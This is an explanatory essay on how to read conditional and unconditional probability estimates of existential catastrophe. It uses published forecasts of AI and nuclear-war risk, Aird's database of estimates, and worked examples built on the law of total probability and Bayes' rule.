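# Conditional and unconditional estimates of existential catastrophe

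## What a conditional estimate says

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability of one since at least the 1990s, and their estimates come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. Someone who says there is "a 10% risk of catastrophe" is giving an overall, or unconditional, estimate. "A 10% risk of catastrophe if AGI is built" is a conditional estimate, because it covers only the case in which AGI is built. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary.) To work out the overall risk from the conditional estimate, we would also need to know how likely the speaker thinks AGI is and how dangerous they think a world without it would be.

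The first figure is a conditional estimate, the probability of an outcome assuming a stated premise is true. The premise here is that someone builds AGI. The second is an unconditional estimate, which accounts for uncertainty about the premise. It is an average of the risk if the premise is true and the risk if it is false, weighted by how likely each case is. The word "unconditional" can mislead, since it might suggest a risk that stays the same whatever happens.

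### Outcome and window

Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) lists two more, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives in a form with little or no value. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition already covered both the annihilation of Earth-originating intelligent life and a permanent, drastic reduction in its potential.

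*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes existential catastrophes that don't require human extinction: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level forever, a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to keep permanent control of the whole world, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. So a person's estimate for extinction can't exceed their estimate for existential catastrophe over the same period, and it may be much lower. How large a loss counts as existential is partly a matter of choice. Greaves measures the loss in the expected value of the future, and thinks 90% would be a sensible threshold and 50% a reasonable one too.

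The window is the period within which the outcome, or the premise, must occur to count. People who agree about the facts can give very different figures if they use different windows. In 1996 the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. Aird (2020), whose database of published estimates lists conditional and unconditional ones separately, converts this to about 7% per century, which assumes the same risk every year. A conditional estimate may need two windows, because a premise such as "AGI arrives by 2070" has its own deadline and the catastrophe may come later.

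### Degrees of belief

A probability can describe a frequency, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains what goes wrong if we treat every probability this way. If a coin is tossed exactly once, its frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin is. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and existential catastrophe is a clear example of a single case. Its frequency so far is zero, and would also be zero just before it happened.

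The 10% in either statement is therefore a degree of belief, meaning how confident someone is, or ought to be, given their evidence. How confident they ought to be is the evidential probability, which Greaves describes as the objective likelihood of a proposition given a body of evidence. It changes as evidence comes in and differs between people who know different things, so two forecasters can disagree without either having made a mistake. An estimate from 2020 is based on what the forecaster knew in 2020.

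Estimates of natural hazards still rely heavily on past records. In a 2019 calculation included in Aird's database, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. There is no such record for advanced AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gathers reference classes (sets of past events that resemble the one in question) for the risk from superhuman AGI, while granting that such a system is in a real sense unprecedented. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* reviews the available methods and concludes that no single one is best.

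Some people who give estimates also admit that their numbers are rough. When the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated in 2019 how much a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future, he added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." That is a good reason to distrust the second digit of any figure in this field, but a person's probabilities still have to be consistent with one another, even when each is a guess.

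### Three rules and one example

Conditioning narrows the set of possibilities. Roll two dice and 6 of the 36 equally likely results are doubles. Now suppose that the total is 10 or more. Six results remain, two of them doubles, so the probability of a double rises from one in six to one in three. Huang, in *Conditional Probabilities, Independence, Bayes Rule*, a University of Chicago statistics lecture, uses this case to introduce the definition. With A for the premise and C for the catastrophe, it reads:

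P(C | A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided P(A) is greater than 0

The left side is the probability of C given A. It differs from the probability of "A and C", which also accounts for our uncertainty about whether A will happen.

In an example with invented numbers, AGI has a 60% probability of arriving within the window. The probability of existential catastrophe is 10% if it arrives and 1% if it doesn't, from all other causes.

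The multiplication law is the definition turned round. The probability that the premise and the catastrophe both happen equals the probability of the premise times the probability of the catastrophe given the premise:

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A) = 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

This 6% is not yet the unconditional risk, because catastrophe can also strike in the remaining branch, the futures in which the premise is false. The law of total probability adds that branch in. Work out the probability of catastrophe along each branch, then sum:

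P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)
= 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.064

So the unconditional risk is 6.4%. It may help to picture 1,000 equally likely futures, again with the invented numbers:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| AGI does not arrive | 4 | 396 | 400 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The conditional estimate is 60 out of 600, and the unconditional estimate is 64 out of 1,000. Someone who holds these beliefs can sincerely make the first opening statement but must reject the second.

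The usual argument that the overall risk in the example must be 6.4% is about betting. Suppose a forecaster accepts every other number in the example but insists that the overall risk is 10%. Let a degree of belief be the price the forecaster thinks fair for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. The forecaster will then buy a bet on catastrophe for 10 cents, and sell a bet on "AGI and catastrophe" for 6 cents and one on "no AGI and catastrophe" for 0.4 cents. If catastrophe happens, the forecaster collects $1 on the first bet and pays out $1 on one of the other two. If it doesn't, none of the bets pays out. Either way, the forecaster loses 3.6 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the theorem that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is open to one.

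Nobody could collect on a bet that the world will end, but the argument depends only on the prices a person regards as fair, whether or not any bet takes place. Philosophers have raised objections to the argument. It is used here only to show that the forecaster has contradicted himself and must change one of his four numbers.

The remaining rule extends the multiplication law to several steps. For three events it runs:

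P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

East Tennessee State University's *The Definition of Conditional Probability* (2024) states the multiplication rule for any number of events, with each factor conditional on all the events before it. We could use this to split the premise in the running example in two. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 75% chance that AGI becomes technically feasible within the window and, given that it does, an 80% chance that someone builds it. The probability of AGI and catastrophe together is then 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.10, which is again 6%. The other 0.4 percentage points still come from the branch without AGI.

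The words "given that" change the calculation. Huang asks for the chance that five cards from a shuffled pack include no hearts. Each card drawn changes the odds for the next, so we multiply 39/52, 38/51, 37/50 and so on, and get about 22.2%. Wrongly using 39/52 every time would give 23.7%. The error is small because one card reveals little about the next. An estimate that multiplies successive probabilities in this way is called a chain, and its steps can depend on each other far more strongly than the cards do.

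### The reverse conditional

The table also answers a question that nobody has asked yet. Suppose we learn that a catastrophe happened. How likely is it that AGI had arrived? There are 64 catastrophic futures and AGI arrives in 60 of them, so the answer is about 94%. In symbols this is Bayes' rule:

P(A | C) = P(A) × P(C | A) / P(C) = 0.06 / 0.064 = 0.9375

The 94% and the 10% come from the same beliefs about the same two events, but the 10% is the probability of catastrophe given AGI, while the 94% is the probability of AGI given catastrophe. "AGI is present in 94% of catastrophes" sounds more alarming than "catastrophe follows in 10% of the futures with AGI", and a careless reader can easily confuse the two.

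Medical testing is a familiar example of how much the two directions of a conditional probability can differ. Huang describes an HIV test that comes back positive for 98% of infected people and 0.5% of uninfected people. If 1 person in 300 is infected, a person who tests positive has a 39.6% chance of being infected. The test is accurate, but there are so many more uninfected people that false positives outnumber true positives.

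The reverse conditional also changes with the probability of the premise, while the forward conditional need not. If the chance of AGI falls from 60% to 6% and the 10% and 1% stay the same, the reverse figure falls from 94% to 39%, even though AGI would be exactly as dangerous if it arrived. The reverse conditional is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous AGI is. It can help someone decide where to look for most of the risk, but even this use requires care because it counts every catastrophe in the AGI branch, whatever the cause. If other hazards carry the same 1% risk with or without AGI, roughly 6 of the 60 catastrophes in the top row would have happened anyway.

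### Why people state conditional figures

The main reason to publish conditional estimates as well as the unconditional risk, which counts everything, is that a single total doesn't show what people disagree about. In an interview that Aird quotes, Ord breaks his 10% estimate for AI over the next century into about a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity and about a 20% chance that, if we do, we fail to keep control of our future. He then asks his critics which part they dispute. Those who give a very different first number have to explain why they depart from what he takes to be the typical view of AI experts and the public, while those who give a much lower second number have to explain why the people working on the problem find it so hard.

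In a 2020 critique of Ord's book, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's 10%. (Aird notes that Fodor's figure covers only one pathway to catastrophe.) We can't tell from these totals where they disagree. If Fodor shared Ord's 50% estimate that advanced AI will arrive, his total would imply a 0.1% chance of disaster given arrival. If he shared Ord's 20% estimate of disaster given arrival, his total would imply a 0.25% chance of arrival. The first would be a view about safety and the second a view about technology, and quite different evidence bears on each.

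Agreement can be just as misleading, because two forecasters can reach the same total while disagreeing about how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. Both might put the chance of "AGI and catastrophe" at 6%, one because they think AGI is 60% likely and would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, the other because they think AGI is 10% likely and would have a 60% chance of causing it.

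Splitting the figure also makes it easier to revise. A reader who thinks progress since 2020 has raised the chance of arrival to, say, 90% can replace Ord's 50% with that and get 18%. This works only if the 20% stays the same. Aird suspects it may not, because Ord might have given a different figure for a later transition.

The other reason is planning. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%, which multiply to 0.1%. A diplomat trying to prevent the war can use the first number. People who work on how survivors would eat afterwards need the second number rather than the 0.1%, because their work matters only if the war happens. In the same way, a team that designs safeguards for AGI should plan around the 10% in our example rather than a lower figure that also counts futures without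 AGI.

A conditional estimate is the risk planners should expect if they learn that its premise is true, which may differ from the risk if they made the premise true. Greaves gives a case in which a dictatorship has seized the world and, unknown to its subjects, AI technology has made its rule permanent. Conditional on people discovering this, the future looks far bleaker than they had thought. But the discovery doesn't worsen anyone's prospects, and preventing it would save nothing. Likewise, the 10% and 1% in the running example do not show that a ban on AGI would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. Governments might cooperate unusually well in many of the futures without AGI, and that cooperation, rather than the absence of AGI, could be keeping the risk at 1%.

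## Finding the premise behind a published figure

Authors rarely label an estimate as conditional or unconditional. The words "if AGI is built" may come three paragraphs before the number, or only in the interviewer's question, or not at all. It helps to ask the same four questions of every figure, in this order:

1. What is the outcome? Extinction, existential catastrophe and the collapse of civilisation are different events, and a figure for one pathway covers less than a figure for all of them.
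2. What is the window? Look for the date by which the outcome must occur and, if there is a premise, the date by which that must come true.
3. What premise does the author state? Look for "if", "given" and "assuming", and read the survey question as well as the answer.
4. What else does the author take for granted? Authors often assume that a technology will arrive, that people will respond to the danger in a certain way, or that the analysis contains no serious mistake.

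The last two questions are the hard ones, and imagining a bet again helps answer them. If nobody ever builds AGI, a bet on "catastrophe, given AGI" is void and both sides get their money back, but whoever bet against "catastrophe from AI this century" wins. If we can't tell which would happen to a bet on a published figure, we haven't found the figure's premise yet.

### Sorting a database of estimates

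Aird (2020) had to answer these questions for dozens of other people's figures. He announced his spreadsheet of them in April of that year, in *Database of existential risk estimates*. Three researchers had already compiled a collection of estimates between 2017 and 2020 to accompany a paper on methods, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk.

He lists unconditional estimates of outcomes about as bad as an existential catastrophe on one sheet and conditional estimates of such outcomes on the next. A third sheet covers less extreme events, including those that the conditional estimates assume. Ord's overall estimate of a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is on the first sheet, his 2% assuming a war occurs is on the second, and his 5% for the war itself is on the third.

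Some of the figures are hard to place, however, because the people who made the estimates did not have this rule in mind. Two entries come from surveys of AI experts about the long-run effect of machines as capable as people. In the first, which Müller and Bostrom published in 2016, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" effect was 18%. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, so Aird put the 18% on the conditional sheet. In the second, from 2017, the figure was 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, and it is on the unconditional sheet. But the 5% looks conditional too, because it makes little sense to ask about a machine's effects without supposing that the machine exists. Anyone who wants to use it as an overall risk would do well to read the original question first.

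Luke Oman's estimate is even harder to interpret. In 2012 he was asked about a scenario from a paper he had co-written, in which a nuclear war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. He estimated the probability of human extinction "resulting from" it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Aird thinks this is the chance of extinction if the scenario occurs, but says he isn't sure. If we use Ord's 5% for the chance of the war, the overall risk on Aird's reading is one-twentieth of what it would be if Oman had already included that chance.

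Some of the unconditional figures are Aird's own calculations. In a 2016 article on nuclear security, Peter McIntyre gave a range of 2–20% and a separate figure of 30%. Aird multiplied them to get a 0.6–6% reduction in humanity's future potential. McIntyre used a 200-year window, but Aird wondered whether 200 was a typo for 100.

Published figures can also refer to different outcomes. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds were "no better than fifty-fifty" that our present civilisation would survive the century. His figure appears in the same list as estimates of human extinction, though civilisation could end in a much less severe disaster. The AI researcher Adam Gleave answered a question about the chance that advanced AI "poses a significant risk of harm". Aird left his answer out of the database because it could have meant either the probability of harm or the probability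 of there being a risk.

In the 2023 version of the spreadsheet, Aird still warns that it is often hard to know what people are estimating or what conditions they assume. He adds that he may have misread some of the estimates and advises readers to check the original source.

### Ord's 1 in 10

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, or by 2120. He stated no premise, so the figure is unconditional. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he explained that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction. An AI that went badly wrong might keep people alive for its own purposes, and he would count that as an existential catastrophe too.

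Ord gives roughly an even chance of AI that surpasses humanity, and a 1 in 5 chance that we then lose control of our future. Multiplying these gives his whole 10%, so any risk from less capable AI must be outside the figure or too small to change it after rounding. He also words the first step slightly differently in the book and the interview. The book refers to AI agents that can outperform humans at almost every task, and the interview refers to "something more intelligent than humanity". Someone could accept one of these as an even chance and not the other.

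Ord's 1 in 5 estimate depends on the probability he starts with before looking at the evidence. He told 80,000 Hours that he saw no reason to start near zero and wait for someone to prove that AI is dangerous. He would start with a chance of losing control between 5% and 95%. He said that because the evidence is thin, people who start with different probabilities won't necessarily end up agreeing. A critic who thinks extraordinary claims should start at one in a thousand could therefore accept all of Ord's evidence and still reject his estimate.

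He doesn't claim much precision either. In the book he says the true figure for each risk could easily be three times higher or lower, which for AI means about 3% to 30%. In the interview he called 2% "not all that different" from his own 10%.

Ord's estimates also depend on how he expects humanity to respond. They allow for the chance that "we get our act together" and make substantial efforts to reduce the risks, whereas forecasters often assume "business as usual", in which people go on giving a risk as much attention as they give it now. His estimate of total existential risk over the century is 1 in 6. In 2020, he said his best guess would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks.

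The 1 in 3 is a conditional estimate whose premise is business as usual. The 1 in 6 is unconditional. Ord averaged over good and bad responses by humanity according to how likely he thinks they are, so the figure is not conditional on humanity responding well. If we do better than he expects, the risk will be lower than 1 in 6. He preferred to lead with the unconditional figure partly because business as usual is hard to define. It could mean today's spending, today's rate of growth in spending, or no further effort at all.

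Ord's 1 in 3 under business as usual is for all the risks together and doesn't show how he would divide it among them. We could infer that he puts the AI risk under business as usual at 20%, double his 1 in 10, only if he expected people's efforts to cut every risk by the same proportion.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed the main risks four years after his book was published. He repeated his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI and gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved far. But the reasons behind the AI estimate had changed a good deal. The book focused on AI agents that pursue goals, whereas the leading systems were now language models, which are not agents in themselves. Ord thought this change had mixed effects. Competition between large companies had made things worse, and government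 interest had made them better. The 2024 estimate therefore rests partly on new grounds, so both the talk and the book are relevant to a reader who wants to dispute it.

### Shah's figures with and without intervention

Ord averaged over everything humanity might do. In 2019 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the risk from AI at about 10% without any action by longtermists, people who give great weight to the effects of their actions on the distant future. With their efforts included, his estimate was about 5%. Both figures cover only misalignment, in which AI systems work against human interests, and exclude catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI. Aird lists no time period for either figure.

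Shah gave other figures under other premises in the same period, some of them in replies to questions on a forum:

| Premise | Risk of existential catastrophe | After his 2020 revision |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention by longtermists | about 10% | about 15% |
| None (unconditional) | about 5% | about 9% |
| Longtermists make a surprisingly large effort | 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 | not given |
| Their efforts are very successful | 1 in 1,000 | not given |
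| AI capabilities jump suddenly ("discontinuous takeoff") | about 70% | not given |

Someone could truthfully quote Shah as saying that the risk is one in a thousand or that it is 70%. He warned that the numbers were rough, that the 1 in 20 was even more made up than the 1 in 10, and that he got the others by adjusting the 10%. Aird wasn't sure whether Shah meant, in the first row, no *additional* intervention, with existing work continuing, or none at all.

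The 70% also lets us infer a belief that Shah didn't state. By the law of total probability, the overall risk can't be smaller than the chance of a sudden jump times the risk given a jump. If the overall risk is 5% and the risk given a jump is 70%, the chance of a jump can be at most about 7%. Shah's "1 in 20" therefore implies he thought AI would very probably improve gradually. A reader who thinks a sudden jump is as likely as not can't accept both the 5% and the 70%. Shah seems to have noticed this tension, since he gave his pessimism about sudden jumps as the reason for raising his estimate to 9% in 2020.

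People cited Shah's 1 in 20 as an optimist's view. When he revised it, another commenter joked that they might have to stop doing so, and added that the label had been a little misleading anyway, given what the estimate was about. Shah replied that whether he counted as an optimist depended on whom he was compared with. He wouldn't have been surprised by a median of around 50% at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he would look optimistic. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he thought even 5% would put him on the pessimistic side.

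### A conditional figure without a total

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, one participant asked for an explicit probability, and a commenter declined to give more than a conditional one. The commenter put the probability of an existential catastrophe through AI above 95%, assuming that the first "science AGI" systems are about as opaque as the leading machine-learning systems of 2020 and that nothing has already overturned the world order, for instance by putting a single power in charge of everything. The commenter defined a "science AGI" as a system that can match top human thinkers in at least two largely unrelated hard sciences, such as particle physics and organic chemistry.

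The commenter had no unconditional figure that felt "similarly confident/stable", but thought both premises were likely to be true together, which sets a rough lower limit on the overall risk. If "likely" meant 80%, for example, the risk would be at least 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. If it meant 60%, the limit would be 57%. We don't know what probability the commenter had in mind, so we can't quote them as believing in a 95% risk or any other overall figure.

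The commenter also didn't list the premise that somebody builds "the first such systems", which can't be opaque unless they exist. The commenter set no deadline for either the systems or the catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's question stopped at 2070. The commenter admitted that the two propositions were different, so the gap between the two numbers overstates, or at least obscures, how much the two people disagree.

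### The premise that the analysis is sound

A calculated risk has a further premise, which is that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors can't have counted the chance that their own argument is wrong, so what they have really estimated is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. With A now standing for "the argument is sound", the law of total probability gives the overall figure, and the remaining branch consists of the futures in which the argument has a hidden flaw. Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that even then the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. Both are illustrative numbers that Ord and his co-authors chose:

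P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)
= 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. We therefore need to know how often arguments like this one fail, and how likely a catastrophe would be if this one did. Checking the report's arithmetic to another decimal place would be a waste of time. Even if a report concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, the overall probability isn't zero, because that conclusion depends on the argument being right.

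Retraction rates offer a rough check on the guess that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues looked at a large database of biomedical papers and found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retraction catches only serious mistakes that somebody notices, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. However, biomedicine may be more prone to error than physics, and the rate for one field is weak evidence about another.

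An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed in its background theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model ignored a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

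Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, which some people feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The safety argument for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, had already proved flawed. Physicists put that machine's risk of producing a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. There was in fact a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth and the Moon having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be here to observe this if the Earth hadn't survived. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out, the machine had already been running for five years. Their corrected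 figure was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but it relied on a complex model of planet formation that might also be flawed.

Ord and colleagues asked how confident we would have to be in the Large Hadron Collider's safety before switching it on. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments as good as the safety report contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below 0.15%. They objected that nobody had given a substantial argument that it was below this level, though they did not claim that it was higher.

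The strongest safety report argued that black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both of those arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that the black holes would grow too slowly to matter. This is better than a single calculation, because a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses covers some of the cases in which the first is wrong. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the report, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. We could accept that figure as the overall risk only if we also put the chance that the physics is wrong *and* the Earth is destroyed below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure of an argument.

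Allowing for a flaw in an estimate of one in a billion almost always raises the average, because there is almost no room below that figure. With an estimate of 10%, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should take such reports at face value, the overall probability in their example is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

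Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change, about 1 in 1,000 over the century, rests mainly on the possibility that the models are missing something. He told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no mechanism by which warming could plausibly destroy humanity's potential, but he pointed out that nuclear weapons had existed for almost forty years before anyone thought of nuclear winter.

Most estimates of AI risk are far larger than one in a billion, and Ord and colleagues say that a small chance of error hardly matters for estimates that large. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. But the arguments about AI are not nearly as secure as those of particle physics. As an invented example, suppose that an analysis puts the risk from AI at 5%, that there is a 30% chance that it is badly wrong, and that the risk would be 20% if it were. The overall risk is 0.70 × 5% plus 0.30 × 20%, or 9.5%. If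 the risk in the second case were 1%, the total would be 3.8%. Correcting for possible error can therefore raise or lower the estimate by enough to matter. Before making this correction, we should check whether the author already has. A considered personal estimate such as Ord's 1 in 10 is supposed to include doubts about the arguments behind it, while the output of a model usually doesn't.

### What "p(doom)" leaves open

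In conversation, people often give a single number called their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. The term has no agreed outcome, time window or premise, and the same person can give several answers in a minute. In a 2014 interview, the researcher Stuart Armstrong first indicated a two in three chance that humanity would survive AI. He then put the chance at 50% if the AI was "actually superintelligent" and 60% for AI in general. Aird lists the chance of not surviving as "50, 40, or 33%", and couldn't tell whether Armstrong meant extinction or existential catastrophe more broadly. If Armstrong hadn't mentioned his premises, the figures would look like indecision.

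More recent statements are often less explicit. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told CBS News in April 2025 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems would take over, and called it a wild guess. The outcome is fairly clear, since a takeover by AI is narrower than "doom" and excludes, for example, a pandemic that terrorists design with an AI's help. But his statement includes no date and doesn't make clear whether he was assuming that AI will become more capable than people. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Here even the outcome is unclear, because extinction would qualify but a lasting dictatorship or a long economic disaster might too, and only some of these are existential catastrophes.

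How much the missing premise matters depends on what else the speaker believes. If the speaker thinks that only AGI could cause the disaster and is 95% sure that AGI is coming, a conditional estimate of 25% becomes an unconditional 24%, so the premise hardly matters. If the speaker instead gives AGI an even chance, a p(doom) of 20% could mean 20% if AGI arrives and 10% overall, or 40% if AGI arrives and 20% overall. An interviewer with time for one more question could ask what the number would be if the speaker knew that AGI was coming.

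## Checking which worlds the premise covers

A speaker who puts the risk at 20% "if AGI is coming" has told us the premise, but that premise is true in many different futures. AGI could come in 2030 or 2090, from one company or from fifty, and few people think all of those futures are equally dangerous. A conditional estimate is an average over every future in which its premise is true, weighted by how likely each would then be. To see how the average works, sort those futures into groups, S₁, S₂ and so on, that don't overlap and together cover the whole premise. The law of total probability, applied inside the premise, then gives:

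P(C | A) = P(S₁ | A) × P(C | A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × P(C | A and S₂) + ...

Authors need to estimate both each group's share of the futures in which the premise is true and the risk within that group. They usually publish only the total risk. That does little harm if the risk is similar in every group, but for nuclear war the risk varies between groups.

### The scale of a nuclear war

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress ordered, sets out four scenarios for scientists to model. They are a single detonation, an exchange of 150 warheads between regional powers, a strategic exchange of 400, and a large exchange of 2,000 between major powers. All four are nuclear wars in the ordinary sense. The committee gave no probabilities for them, so the ones in this table are invented, as are the risks:

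| Scale of war | Share of nuclear wars | Risk of extinction | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detonation | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 warheads | 25% | 0.01% | 0.0025% |
| 400 warheads | 10% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| 2,000 warheads | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Any nuclear war | 100% | | 0.1075% |

The risk of extinction given nuclear war is about 0.11%, and 93% of it comes from the 5% of wars that are full exchanges of 2,000 warheads. This average is far too high for a single detonation and too low by a factor of almost 19 for a full exchange. A forecaster who agreed with every risk in the table, but thought that 10% of nuclear wars would be full exchanges and took the extra five points from single detonations, would get an average almost twice as high.

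Published figures are based on different kinds of war. Ord's 2% is for a "full-scale" war, while Oman's estimate, if it is conditional at all, is for a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot. Ord's figure is 200 to 2,000 times higher. The size of the war probably doesn't explain the gap, since 150 million tonnes is an enormous amount of soot. The gap may arise partly because Oman estimated the chance of extinction alone, while Ord also counted a permanent collapse.

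*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a median expert estimate of 5% for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045. Ord also gave 5%, but for a full-scale war within a century. A war that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive, so it would be a mistake to multiply the study's 5% by Ord's 2%.

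An unconditional figure can also leave the scale of the war unclear. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. According to Aird, the median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 1% from nuclear wars and 0.03% from nuclear terrorism. To convert the 1% to a conditional figure, we would need the participants' own probability of war. Using Ord's 5% probability of war would give a 20% chance of extinction given war, ten times his own estimate of 2%. If the participants thought war was 30% likely, the result would be about 3%.

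In 2018, David Denkenberger, who works on ways to feed people after a disaster, built a model that multiplies an annual probability of full-scale nuclear war by the damage such a war would do. He got an expected loss of about 0.29% of humanity's long-term potential per year, or about 25% over a century at that rate, compared with Ord's 0.1%. Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051% per year, or about 5% over a century.

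Aird reports that Denkenberger estimated the damage by sending a survey to 31 researchers, and received seven replies, one of them his own. He based the probability of war on a 2013 study by Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and colleagues, who used a fault tree. This method starts from an unwanted event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, such as a false alarm that officers don't recognise as false in time. The study covers only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. It doesn't cover deliberate war, or war between India and Pakistan. Multiplying the two estimates therefore makes sense only if the seven respondents were picturing a war like the one in the fault tree.

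### Nuclear winter and survival

Most of the argument about extinction is about nuclear winter, because the blasts themselves would leave most countries untouched. The National Academies committee describes the process from the explosions to crop failure. The heat and blast start fires. If there is enough fuel and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm whose hot column of air carries soot upwards. Soot in the lower atmosphere soon settles or rains out, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where air hardly mixes vertically, can remain for years and spread round the world. It blocks sunlight, so the land cools quickly, and rainfall changes within about two weeks. The oceans respond more slowly and could stay cold for decades after the smoke clears. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. Crops would then fail in countries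 that took no part in the war.

Every stage is seriously uncertain, and the committee concluded that these uncertainties accumulate. It found them relatively large for the fires and the human response. Modern cities may not burn like the ones in historical records, and nobody knows how rubble burns compared with standing buildings or how much soot would rain out before reaching the stratosphere. The death toll also depends on whether trade continues and whether governments share food. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's arsenals hold, and some assumed every weapon would be fired, when about half is more likely.

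*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided over the climate effects. The Academies' report couldn't settle the dispute, because the committee ran no models and didn't connect its four scenarios to particular outcomes. Radioactive fallout was outside its remit. But its account of the fires shows that the number of warheads is an imperfect way to sort nuclear wars. A hundred and fifty warheads on crowded cities might produce more soot than 400 on remote missile silos. The damage also need not rise in proportion to the smoke, because once the smoke is thick enough, adding more may barely change how much light gets through.

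The main argument for survival is that killing everyone is very hard. A war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and people live on Pacific islands and in the Arctic tundra, where there is little to target. But the cooling after such a war would also affect places that weren't attacked, and it would come too suddenly for farmers to adapt. Trade, medicine and food supplies could break down together. If remote communities survived, humanity would avoid extinction but not necessarily existential catastrophe, since a few thousand islanders might never rebuild a civilisation.

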